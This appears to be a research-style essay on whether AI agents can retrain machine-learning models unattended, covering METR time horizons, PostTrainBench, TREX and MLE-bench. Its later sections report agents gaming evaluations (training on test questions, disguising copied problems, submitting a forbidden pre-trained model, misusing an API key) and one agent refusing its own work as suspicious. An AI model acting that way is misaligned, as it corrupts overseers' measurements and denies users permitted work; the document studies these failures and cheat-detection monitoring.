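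The 80% figure is also uncertain. For the models in the original paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% figure. For Opus 4.6 it was roughly ten times shorter, at a little over one hour compared with about 12 hours. METR's March analysis shows that part of this gap comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve flatter. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. But the failures on easy tasks were real, and an unattended system would have to operate despite them.

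### The newest figures, and the ceiling of the task set

By early 2026 the best models were close to exhausting METR's set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR announced the enlarged set in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. With so few hard tasks, the results became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

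On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper.

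The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

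Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't represent equal progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) statistically analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. All of the leading models' recent growth has been above 30 minutes.

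### What METR counts as messy

Nearly all of these tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. To see what happens without these, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, giving one point for each factor present. The table shows eight of the factors, with examples from the drone model that has to be retrained for winter.

| Factor | METR's meaning, in brief | Example in the winter job |
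|---|---|---|
| Unstated scoring | The instructions leave out part of what counts, so the best trade-off is unclear | How many false alarms one missed vehicle is worth |
| Unstated requirements | A result can meet every written condition and still be useless | An accurate model that needs a minute per picture |
| No provided check | The agent has no ready-made way to test its answer | No labelled winter pictures exist yet |
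| Changing surroundings | Conditions change even if the agent does nothing | The snow melts while the agent is working |
| Scarce resource | Success depends on careful use of something that the agent can't easily replace | Experts have time to label only a few hundred pictures |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak human professional could easily do permanent damage early on | Tuning on the only test pictures, which spoils them as a test |
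| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's action caused a change | Accuracy drops just after both an update and a snowstorm |
| Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of poor choices | The enemy builds decoys that fool the new model |

The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The winter job could have all eight factors in the table. It arguably has three more, because it comes from real life, no program can score it completely, and the agent has to gather information it couldn't know in advance. That would give it a score of about 11, making it messier than any task in METR's original set.

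Agents did worse on messy tasks than their length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But messiness explained only a quarter of the variation. The raters had also picked factors they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the effect may be smaller for other models.

The session logs suggest two reasons for the failures. Without a test to run, agents often couldn't tell whether their solution was right. They also guessed when they could have looked things up. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file documenting a software interface, but agents typically opened it only after their guesses caused errors.

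Making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for an agent. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones in a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. The new instructions left out the phrase, so o1 searched more broadly.

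### Work that passes the tests but isn't usable

Automatic scoring can miss much of what makes work useful. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the original developers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that the projects could accept none of them as they stood. Even the four that passed the hidden tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting.

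The reviewers estimated that repairing one of those four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed to do the tasks from scratch. The sample is tiny and the estimates are rough, but they suggest that an agent's work can save a lot of labour even when it isn't ready to use.

In METR's larger study of code review, from March 2026, four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the agents' results for this strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of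 the agents' changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Some rejections were about style, which matters less in retraining because the main product is a model, not a shared code base. But maintainers also rejected changes that didn't fix the problem or that broke something else. A retrained detector can fail in the same way if it improves on the test pictures but gets worse on a type of vehicle missing from the test.

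The November 2026 update has more evidence on work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation task resembles a part of retraining in which someone has to decide which winter pictures would show that a new model works. The best models can now finish week-long tasks with a clear answer, so length alone doesn't explain their trouble with designing evaluations.

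### A delay or a different kind of skill

Agents clearly succeed less often on messy work, but they may not improve more slowly on it. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a messier and a tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. In the study of code review, improvement was slower under human judgment by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. In one of the three projects, the trend ran the other way.

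If agents improve at the same rate on messy and tidy work, messiness only delays them, and perhaps not for long. If an agent's horizon were ten times shorter on messy work and both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the messy horizon would reach today's tidy one in about a year. It would take about two years if the doubling time went back to seven months.

The argument that judgment is a different kind of skill rests on how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes about METR's original tasks. A company can train models on any such task, so progress on benchmarks may partly reflect practice on similar problems. Choosing what to measure is much harder to practise, because no program can score the choice. If this argument is right, the horizon on tidy tasks could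 keep doubling while judgment improves slowly.

The parallel trends are only weak evidence against this view because they come from models released up to spring 2025 and from tasks with at most 8 of the 16 factors. The November results, which come from newer models and involve more judgment, fit the idea of a separate skill better. But they measure success at only one time, so a long delay could also explain them. METR's 2025 update suggests that the gap between automatic scoring and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if language models can learn to grade messy work well enough to train other models on it.

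For retraining, it also matters which factors make the job messy. Agents can learn to read the documentation first or to ask how many false alarms are acceptable, but better habits won't supply missing labels or stop an opponent from building decoys. Human engineers have the same problems. Premise 1 holds well for jobs of about a working day with a score to aim for, and probably for longer ones. When nobody has defined the score, it is safest for now if people choose the test pictures and decide which errors matter most, and the agent does the training.

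## Preparing data and repairing failed training runs

Most benchmarks give the agent clean data and a working set-up, so they provide little evidence on premise 2, that agents can prepare data and repair failures. Preparing data also covers four tasks of very different difficulty. For the drone model that has to cope with winter, they are:

- Finding existing data: locating pictures that someone has already collected, such as another unit's winter archive.
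- Cleaning data: removing duplicates, damaged files and wrong labels, and converting everything to one format.
- Generating synthetic examples: making artificial data, such as summer pictures with computer-drawn snow.
- Obtaining new labels from the world: getting the true answer for a fresh picture from someone who can find it out, such as a patrol that has inspected the vehicle.

An agent with a computer and an internet connection can find, clean and generate data without help. But new labels depend on people, sensors and access to the site, because the agent can't physically inspect things such as a vehicle in a snowfield.

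Two benchmarks from 2026 cover much more of this work than the Kaggle competitions do, although both use language models instead of pictures. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents train small language models without giving them any data. *TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for fine-tuning language models and tests it on FT-Bench, a set of ten tasks, only some of which come with training data.

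| Benchmark | Finding data | Cleaning data | Generating examples | New labels from the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | No, data supplied | Some | Not required | No |
| 1GC-7RC | No, data supplied | No, a locked program does it | Not required | No |
| PostTrainBench | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent chooses | No |
| FT-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent chooses | No |

### Ten hours with a raw language model

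A language model's first training, on huge amounts of text, produces a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Post-training trains the base model further to follow instructions or do a particular task. In PostTrainBench, the agent receives a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics card. It has internet access and a program that scores its model on the target test. It gets no starter code, training data or settings, and its instructions forbid it to ask anyone for feedback.

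Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, for a total of 28 jobs. The leading agents did each job three times. The rules ban training on the test's questions and starting from a model other than the one assigned. If a checking program flags a run for cheating, that run gets the untrained model's score. One job with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost roughly $25 in language-model fees and up to $30 for the graphics card.

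The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper. It compares them with the results for the untrained base models and for the versions their makers post-trained and released. The base models appear twice because a few solved examples in the question help them a lot.

| Test | Base models, no examples | Base models, a few examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' own versions |
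|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

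The weight of each test is 1 / (makers' score − base score), scaled so that the weights add up to one. A point gained in competition mathematics therefore counts three times as much as a point in function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program).

The function-calling test accounts for all of Opus 4.6's 5.1-point lead over base models prompted with a few solved examples, contributing about 5.5 points. On the other six tests together, ten hours of training helped about as much as putting solved examples in the prompt. Opus 4.6's result therefore looks narrower than the broad post-training competence that the research group Epoch AI says the final score reflects.

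The likely reason is that much of the early gain comes from teaching the model the right answer format. A base model often produces a correct answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. On the multiple-choice science test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily by teaching format alone, and think 50% will require better methods. A vehicle detector already gives its answers in the right format, so retraining it for winter requires making those answers more accurate, which is harder. The Kaggle results are better evidence of whether agents can do that, as long as someone supplies the labels.

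Results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so some of the models it trained were excellent and others had learned almost nothing. An armed force that retrains every few weeks would need much steadier results.

Scores have risen quickly. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, from November, reached 17.1%. The later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the 2026 ICML conference, gives 27.9% for the best agent and still 51.1% for the makers' versions. A third-party table from November 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.8% on version 1.2 of the benchmark, which uses a different set of tests. That score therefore doesn't extend the earlier trend and is weak evidence of how close agents are to 51.1%.

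### An uneven comparison with the makers

The agent had only ten hours on one GPU, whereas the makers' post-training can take thousands of GPU hours, and expert teams refine it over many attempts.

But the time limit probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit, often after two or three hours. Opus 4.5 used more of its time but made little progress after the fifth hour. When Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

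The agents had an advantage too, because they trained a separate model for each test. A maker's version has to chat, reason, write programs, work in several languages and behave safely, all in one model. This helps to explain the three cases in which agents won:

| Base model and test | Best agent | Maker's own version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B, function calling | 91% | 84% |
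| Gemma-3-4B, graduate-level science | 33% | 31% |

The SmolLM3 result is the most impressive because Hugging Face had trained that model specifically to use tools. The science result is only two points better, which could be luck with so many runs to choose from. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which achieved the 89%, had trained on the test's data in some of its other function-calling runs.

These narrow wins are more relevant to retraining than the average is. A unit that wants its drone model to find vehicles in snow doesn't need it to do anything unrelated. But PostTrainBench doesn't measure what else a model can still do after training, so its scores wouldn't show whether a drone model retrained for snow could still find vehicles on grass.

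### How agents find and make training data

Agents in PostTrainBench could choose any training method, but nearly all chose supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They put their effort into the data and the settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training program for each job. Most of the data came from public collections on related subjects, but some agents wrote their own. For the health test, Opus 4.5 made up patients' questions, such as one about several days of headaches, and wrote suitable answers.

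Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, has built an agent called ml-intern specifically for this work. Roucher's launch statement, also titled *ml-intern*, describes three jobs. In the first, the agent followed citations from the science test's paper to find two suitable datasets. It added seven sets of questions filtered by difficulty and trained Qwen3-1.7B twelve times. The model's score rose from 10% to 32% in under ten hours, compared with 23% for the best attempt by Claude Code.

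In the second job, the agent inspected the available health datasets and judged them too poor to use, so it wrote a program that generated 1,100 synthetic examples covering emergencies, cautious answers and several languages, and repeated them 50 times in training. Roucher reports that the result beat OpenAI's Codex by 60% on the health test. In the third job, the agent used reinforcement learning to train a model for competition mathematics. The model's rewards rose and then collapsed, so the agent ran experiments to isolate the cause until training worked.

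The source is a company advertising its product, and it gives no figures for repeated runs. According to Rank and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B already scores 26% on the same test when it sees a few examples, so most of the 22-point rise to 32% could come from learning the format. Still, data preparation requires judgments like rejecting the available data as too poor, and these are hard to find in benchmarks that supply the data.

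In a more recent example, closer to everyday engineering, *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) describes how one of the two wanted a smaller version of a model that rewrites requests for an image generator. The original has 9 billion parameters and needs about 20 GB of memory. The agent had it label 8,797 example requests and trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small model was ready the next day, and the computing cost $16. It runs without a graphics card and returns valid output 99.7% of the time. That figure measures only format, so it doesn't show that the rewritten requests are as good as the original's.

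### What two hundred experiments achieved

The TREX agent, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, provides more detailed evidence of how often work on data improves results. It divides the job between two language models. A "Researcher" reads papers, looks for datasets and plans each experiment, and an "Executor" writes the programs and runs them on a computer cluster. Each experiment usually trains three to five variants. The harness then picks an earlier experiment for the next one to build on, favoring both good results and lines of work it has explored little.

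On FT-Bench, Ma and colleagues gave TREX up to 20 rounds per task to improve Qwen3-1.7B, with at most 50,000 training examples per experiment. The ten tasks include writing notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, designing molecules and answering legal questions. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all of them. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro served as the Researcher, the improved model also beat a model about 140 times its size on five tasks, though the larger model had not been trained specifically for them.

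A starting dataset seems to make a large difference. On molecule design, which came with training data, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.68. On computer-science knowledge, where TREX had to build the training set from nothing, the score rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, and on tool use from 0.58 to 0.65. The tasks differ in other ways, but Ma and colleagues also observed that TREX needed more research and more rounds when it had no data to start from.

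The table counts the experiments after the first baseline for each task, with Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher.

| What the experiment changed | Attempts | Ran successfully | Improved the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and processing of data | 91 | 76 | 16 |
| Synthetic data | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| Training method or settings | 59 | 52 | 13 |
| Total | 200 | 173 | 38 |

About 70% of the attempts concerned data. Most experiments ran, but fewer than one in five improved the result. An agent therefore needs enough computing power to run many experiments that don't help, and a reliable way to identify the ones that do.

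With the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B as the Researcher, 147 of 200 experiments ran and only 17 improved the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the Executor in both cases, so the extra failures probably came from worse plans rather than worse programming.

Good tools also helped. TREX has a library of ready-made functions for processing data. When Ma and colleagues removed it for two tasks, the gains were much smaller and data-processing errors interrupted more of the training runs. An armed force could apply this result directly by having engineers write and test functions for reading its sensor files, so that the agent doesn't have to write new ones for every job.

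Comparisons with human experts are weaker evidence. On financial questions, TREX raised its model's score by 0.205, almost as much as the 0.207 a human team gained with a three-stage method. But the human team started from a different model with 32 billion parameters. TREX also reported its best round for each task, which tends to overstate the gain.

### A run that went wrong twice

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one PostTrainBench run. In that run, Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's performance on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

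The agent began by listing its tasks, checking the time and confirming that the graphics card was there. It tried the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. Then it searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a training program. The program filtered out any exercise that contained one of more than 70 function names used in the test, so that the model wouldn't train on the answers.

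The first training run was set to go through 203,178 exercises twice. A time limit stopped it after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and had an estimated nine hours to go. With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 exercises, doubled the number processed at once and completed a run that went through them a single time.

The evaluation program then crashed because a file was missing from the trained model's folder. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also accepts images and therefore needs an image-processing settings file, even for a text-only test. It downloaded the file from the original model. The evaluation then ran, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

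With 48 minutes left, the agent ran training again, with two passes through 30,000 exercises, and reached 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes in total and cost $4.62 in language-model fees.

The agent diagnosed the missing file well, because the error message gave the file's name but not the reason a text test needed it. It handled the first training run poorly. Each step took about two seconds, so a few minutes of training would have shown that the full run would take about 15 hours, but the agent lost six of its ten hours before it changed the plan. An experienced engineer would normally time a short trial first. According to Sharma and Abid, ML Intern now routinely runs a small test before the real job and asks for a budget before spending anything.

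### Loud failures

Both failures in the recorded run were loud, meaning the program stopped with an error. Agents are good at repairing loud failures because the error message shows that something is wrong and often where. With a silent failure, such as mismatched labels, training finishes normally but the model is wrong.

Kampa and colleagues had few loud failures in 1GC-7RC, where agents improved a working program on one graphics card. Only 6 of the 245 runs, or 2.4%, ended without a valid score:

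- In three runs, an Anthropic agent used a standard function that speeds up training but also changes the name of every parameter in the saved file. The models themselves worked, but the evaluation program couldn't load them. Other agents used the same function and avoided the problem.
- In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus used that function and training crashed every time. The agent tried to delete the line responsible, but its edits failed because the spacing didn't match the file.
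- In another run, Qwen applied random colour changes to the labels as well as the pictures, and the program crashed. The agent found the cause and wrote three corrected programs, but none finished training in time.
- In one run, Opus 4.7 refused to work. In earlier trials it had sometimes mistaken its own working files for suspicious outside code, and a note in the instructions explaining that the files were its own didn't always help.

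The three models that failed to load had trained without error, and the fault appeared only when a different program tried to use them. On a drone, such a fault would appear after the agent had finished its work, unless someone had told the agent to load the model in the drone's software first.

Weaker language models still have trouble with loud failures in longer jobs. In PostTrainBench, many of Qwen3 Max's runs lasted between 30 minutes and three hours and produced no usable model, and on average it scored no better than the untrained base models. The leading agents rarely have this problem, so the part of premise 2 about crashes holds fairly well for them.

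### Silent failures

Whether a mistake causes an error or goes unnoticed can be a matter of luck. In the segmentation task, each picture's label is a second image whose pixel values stand for classes, such as "car" or "background". Qwen's colour changes crashed because the dataset stored these label images in an unusual format. With ordinary greyscale labels, the same mistake would probably have relabelled some cars as other objects without any error message.

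The 2.4% failure rate doesn't include mistakes of this kind, because a run counts as a success if it produces any valid score. Kimi K2.5 produced a valid score in all five of its segmentation runs. The best scored 0.740, but the other four averaged about 0.57, well below the 0.660 of the starting program it had been asked to improve. The causes may have been poor choices rather than bugs. Either way, the usual comparison with the existing model before a release would have caught the four worse models.

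PostTrainBench contains a clearer case. A language model that answers questions relies on a certain pattern of markers showing who is speaking. The agent, Gemini 3 Pro, trained SmolLM3-3B with one pattern, but the evaluation program used another and the rules didn't allow the agent to change it. Training finished normally, and the agent noticed the mismatch only afterwards. Instead of training again, it changed the model's settings so that the evaluation program would treat it as a different type of model and apply the pattern used in training. The agent mentioned this in its final message.

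Agents that notice a model is bad don't always find the cause. In a creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max spent about five hours training models that produced garbled text. Kimi K2.5 had the same trouble with another model, gave up and submitted the developer's finished version of it, which the rules forbid. Garbled text is obvious to anyone who reads it. It would be harder to notice that a detector confuses two types of truck only in falling snow, because its results would look normal on most pictures.

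Several newer systems are designed to make it easier to find what caused a change in results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) keeps data preparation and training in separate components, so that each experiment can change one without changing the other. If the score falls after a change to the data, the data is the likely cause. A "Critic" agent then compares individual answers before and after the change and records its findings for later experiments.

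*AutoSFT* (2026) tries to keep long training and evaluation logs from crowding out more useful information by having a separate agent run and monitor the jobs, save a report and pass on only the report's location. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoTrainess* that post-training is more than a programming problem, because the agent also has to plan, run stable jobs and keep track of its experiments over many hours.

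These designs are reasonable, but Brilliantov and colleagues found that teams of agents did no better than one long session on Kaggle tasks. Changing one component at a time is useful even for a single agent, but it can only reveal mistakes that affect the score. If the training and test data contain the same wrong labels, a model that learns them will score well.

### Labels that nobody has yet

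All the synthetic data described here came from models that could already produce roughly the right answers. The 9-billion-parameter model could label thousands of requests because rewriting requests was its task, and Opus 4.5 could write answers about headaches because it was trained on a lot of medical text. This approach works much less well for a vehicle that no model was trained on. An agent can add snow to old pictures of known vehicles, but it can't show how a new decoy looks through a thermal camera unless someone has recorded one.

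PostTrainBench and FT-Bench also give the agent a finished test with correct answers, and the agent uses the scores to decide what to try next. In the winter job, someone has to label new pictures for the test as well as for training. Even a large archive of battlefield footage can't be used for this until people who know what was there have labelled part of it.

An agent could still reduce that work by sorting the footage, discarding near-identical frames and picking out the few hundred pictures the current model seems least certain about, so that experts label only those. PostTrainBench and FT-Bench don't measure how well agents do this, because neither requires the agent to ask a person for an answer.

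## Whether an agent's own test results can be trusted

An agent that works unattended has to identify its best model and report accurately how good that model is (premise 3). In the TREX experiments, fewer than one attempt in five improved the result, so an agent that can't identify the improvements may well deploy a worse model.

An agent's report can be wrong because the agent made an honest error, because the test is flawed, or because the agent raised its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. These causes sometimes overlap, but they have different remedies.

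### Picking the wrong model by honest mistake

The selection gap is the difference in hidden test score between the model an agent chose and the best model it produced. Some gap is unavoidable because validation scores depend partly on luck. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap when they compared harnesses on MLE-bench, running GLM 5.2 for 24 hours on each of 29 competitions. The scores in the table are average percentages of human leaderboard entries beaten.

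| How the agent used the 24 hours | Model it chose | Best model it produced | Selection gap (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 | 0.8–3.2 |
| Shorter sessions, each continuing from the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Shorter sessions, each continuing from the best program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 | 1.0–5.1 |
| Shorter sessions, balancing good programs against less explored ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 | 2.5–5.4 |
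| Independent attempts, each starting afresh | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 | 4.3–9.6 |

The best model from the independent attempts was about as good as the best one from the long session, so nearly all of the long session's five-point advantage came from choosing better among its models.

The researchers suggest that scores from separate attempts aren't comparable. Within one attempt, the agent judges all its models on the same validation data, but each attempt sets aside its own. Suppose one attempt validates its drone model on pictures from clear days and another uses pictures taken in falling snow. The first model may get the higher score even if it is worse.

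This is only a hypothesis, and the researchers' trial of remedies gives it mixed support. In 12-hour runs, independent attempts had a gap of 5.4 points. The gap fell to 2.0 when all attempts started from a shared simple program with a common validation method, but only to 4.5 when the harness imposed one fixed, hidden validation set on every attempt, which should also have made the scores comparable. The intervals are too wide to show whether the hypothesis is correct.

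Neither remedy improved the agent's final choice of model. With the shared program, the best model the attempts produced beat 63% of human entries instead of 68%, which cancelled the benefit of choosing better. A small gap between the best model and the chosen one therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent did well, since an agent that trains only one model has a gap of zero.

Some published harnesses are much worse than a plain session at selecting which model to submit. With GLM 5.2 on 30 competitions, the gap was 10.6 points for MLEvolve and 11.2 for a newer harness, ScienceFlow. MLEvolve submits the program with the best validation score, which a language model reads from the program's own output. In a third harness, AiScientist, the agent has to compare its candidates before it submits one, and the gap was 1.0 points. AiScientist's submissions beat 61% of human entries, compared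 with 54% for MLEvolve's, even though MLEvolve's best models were, if anything, slightly better.

Poor selection also explains most of the drop in score in the experiment where three parallel sessions could message each other. Their best model scored almost as high as a single session's (68.6 against 69.3), but the model they submitted scored much lower (58.9 against 66.5).

### Wrong scores during the search

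A wrong score does more damage when the agent builds on it. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta with an agent that keeps a collection of programs and develops the best-scoring ones further. The agent ran on eight graphics cards and worked on 30 MLE-bench competitions.

In one version, the agent chose its own validation data and reported its own scores. It beat 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of computing did not improve the result. The researchers attribute this to lucky splits of the data, which made weak programs look strong and misdirected the search. They also saw bugs in the agent's scoring code that produced perfect validation scores on any data, which no better program could then exceed.

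In the other version, a program outside the agent's control did all the scoring. It divided the labelled data once, at random:

- 80% for training, which the agent could see.
- 10% for guiding the search. The agent learned its score on these examples but never saw the labels.
- 10% for the final choice, which played no part in the search.

With this arrangement, the agent beat 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the hidden evaluation with 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, although the averages in their results table imply slightly larger gains. The remaining selection gap was about four points.

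They also checked whether the agent had overfitted, that is, adapted its programs to the examples that guided the search. If it had, choosing the final model with the untouched 10% should have worked clearly better than choosing it with the 10% used in the search. The difference was marginal, so the earlier trouble came mostly from noisy and inconsistent scoring. The researchers warn that overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

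This benefit is far larger than the one Brilliantov and colleagues got from a hidden validation set, probably because their attempts were independent, so a wrong score could spoil only the final choice. In a search that runs for days, attempts build on earlier ones, and a wrong score can misdirect all the work that follows.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that try to improve themselves. Some candidate changes were helpful, but the selection step identified them no better than chance. The differences between published methods were about as large as the noise in a single run. Stronger models didn't clearly reduce the noise, which was typically 3.5 to 4.0 percentage points for all three models tested on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a team's retrained detector gains two points on a test with that much noise, the team can't tell whether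 the detector has improved.

### Tests that give away the answers

Careful scoring doesn't help if the test itself is faulty. One MLE-bench task asks the agent to predict whether a person's online request for a free pizza succeeded. The data for each request includes a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. Only successful requests have a giver, so the field reveals the answer. Chan and colleagues now say that this makes perfect prediction trivial and that the task should be dropped.

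An agent can exploit label leakage like this without being dishonest. If it trains an ordinary model on every available field, it will get an excellent score and report it accurately. The model would still be useless for new requests, because nobody knows the giver before the pizza has arrived.

The benchmark's list of known issues includes four tasks that leak their answers.

| Task | Difficulty group | What gives the answers away |
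|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a pizza request succeeds | Low | A data field names the giver |
| Recognising gestures in video | Medium | The test files still contain the labels |
| Outlining structures in kidney images | Medium | Each test image comes with a file of the correct outlines |
| Finding a smartphone's exact position | High | A log from a more precise receiver reveals the true positions |

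The leaks in the gesture, kidney and smartphone tasks arose when MLE-bench's programs converted Kaggle's data. Kaggle doesn't publish its test answers, so the programs split the public training data into new training and test sets. In the kidney task, the program copied the answer files along with the images. In the smartphone task, it deleted the file of true positions but left the log those positions came from. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired all three tasks before they compared Malena with the published harnesses.

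A speech-recognition task on the same list has a less obvious fault. Its test set should contain only speakers absent from the training data, but the program doesn't separate them properly, so a model can score higher on the test than it would on new voices. The same would happen with a drone model if pictures of one truck, taken seconds apart, ended up in both the training and the test data.

MLE-bench's public leaderboard has a column for known leakage, where a mark means the entrants reported that their agent used leaked test labels. The column covers only entries made after 24 April 2025. An unmarked entry may still have used a leak, because the entrants may not have noticed or mentioned it. A mark also doesn't show which tasks were affected or by how much.

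The four tasks listed as leaking, out of 75, are worth 5.3 points, so they can explain at most about a third of the 16-point lead that Disarray, which declared leakage, had over MLEvolve. The rest must come from skill or from leaks that nobody has listed. The maintainers postponed repairs because changing the tasks would invalidate existing entries, and the faults were still there in October 2026.

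### Agents that break the rules

PostTrainBench's written rules forbid agents from training on the target test, using another model, or using the OpenAI access key for anything except scoring the tests that need it. Rank and colleagues describe violations of all three rules.

The most common problem was training on test data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the graduate-level science test and repeated them ten times in training. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to target those failures.

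Other cases are closer to honest mistakes that an engineer in a hurry could easily make. The function-calling data available online has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often missed this and trained on the test for three of the four base models. Opus 4.6 once used a public collection that happened to include problems derived from the programming test.

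Kimi K2.5, which submitted the developer's finished model after its own training had failed, admitted this in a note inside its program.

The access-key case shows how an agent can lose track of a rule during a long job. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's service. Several failed training runs later, with about three hours left, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still process.

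The researchers used another agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, as a judge to detect cheating. The judge reads the code from each run, which its instructions describe as a student's work, and gives one verdict on the training data and one on the model. If it can't determine whether the training data overlaps with the test, it must count that as a violation. Its instructions don't mention misuse of the access key. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may miss cheating or raise false alarms, and they give no error rate.

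In the later part of the study, the judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for training on test data. Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs, eight of them on the programming test. It attempted that test 12 times, so if no run received more than one flag, the judge flagged two thirds of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro received no flags.

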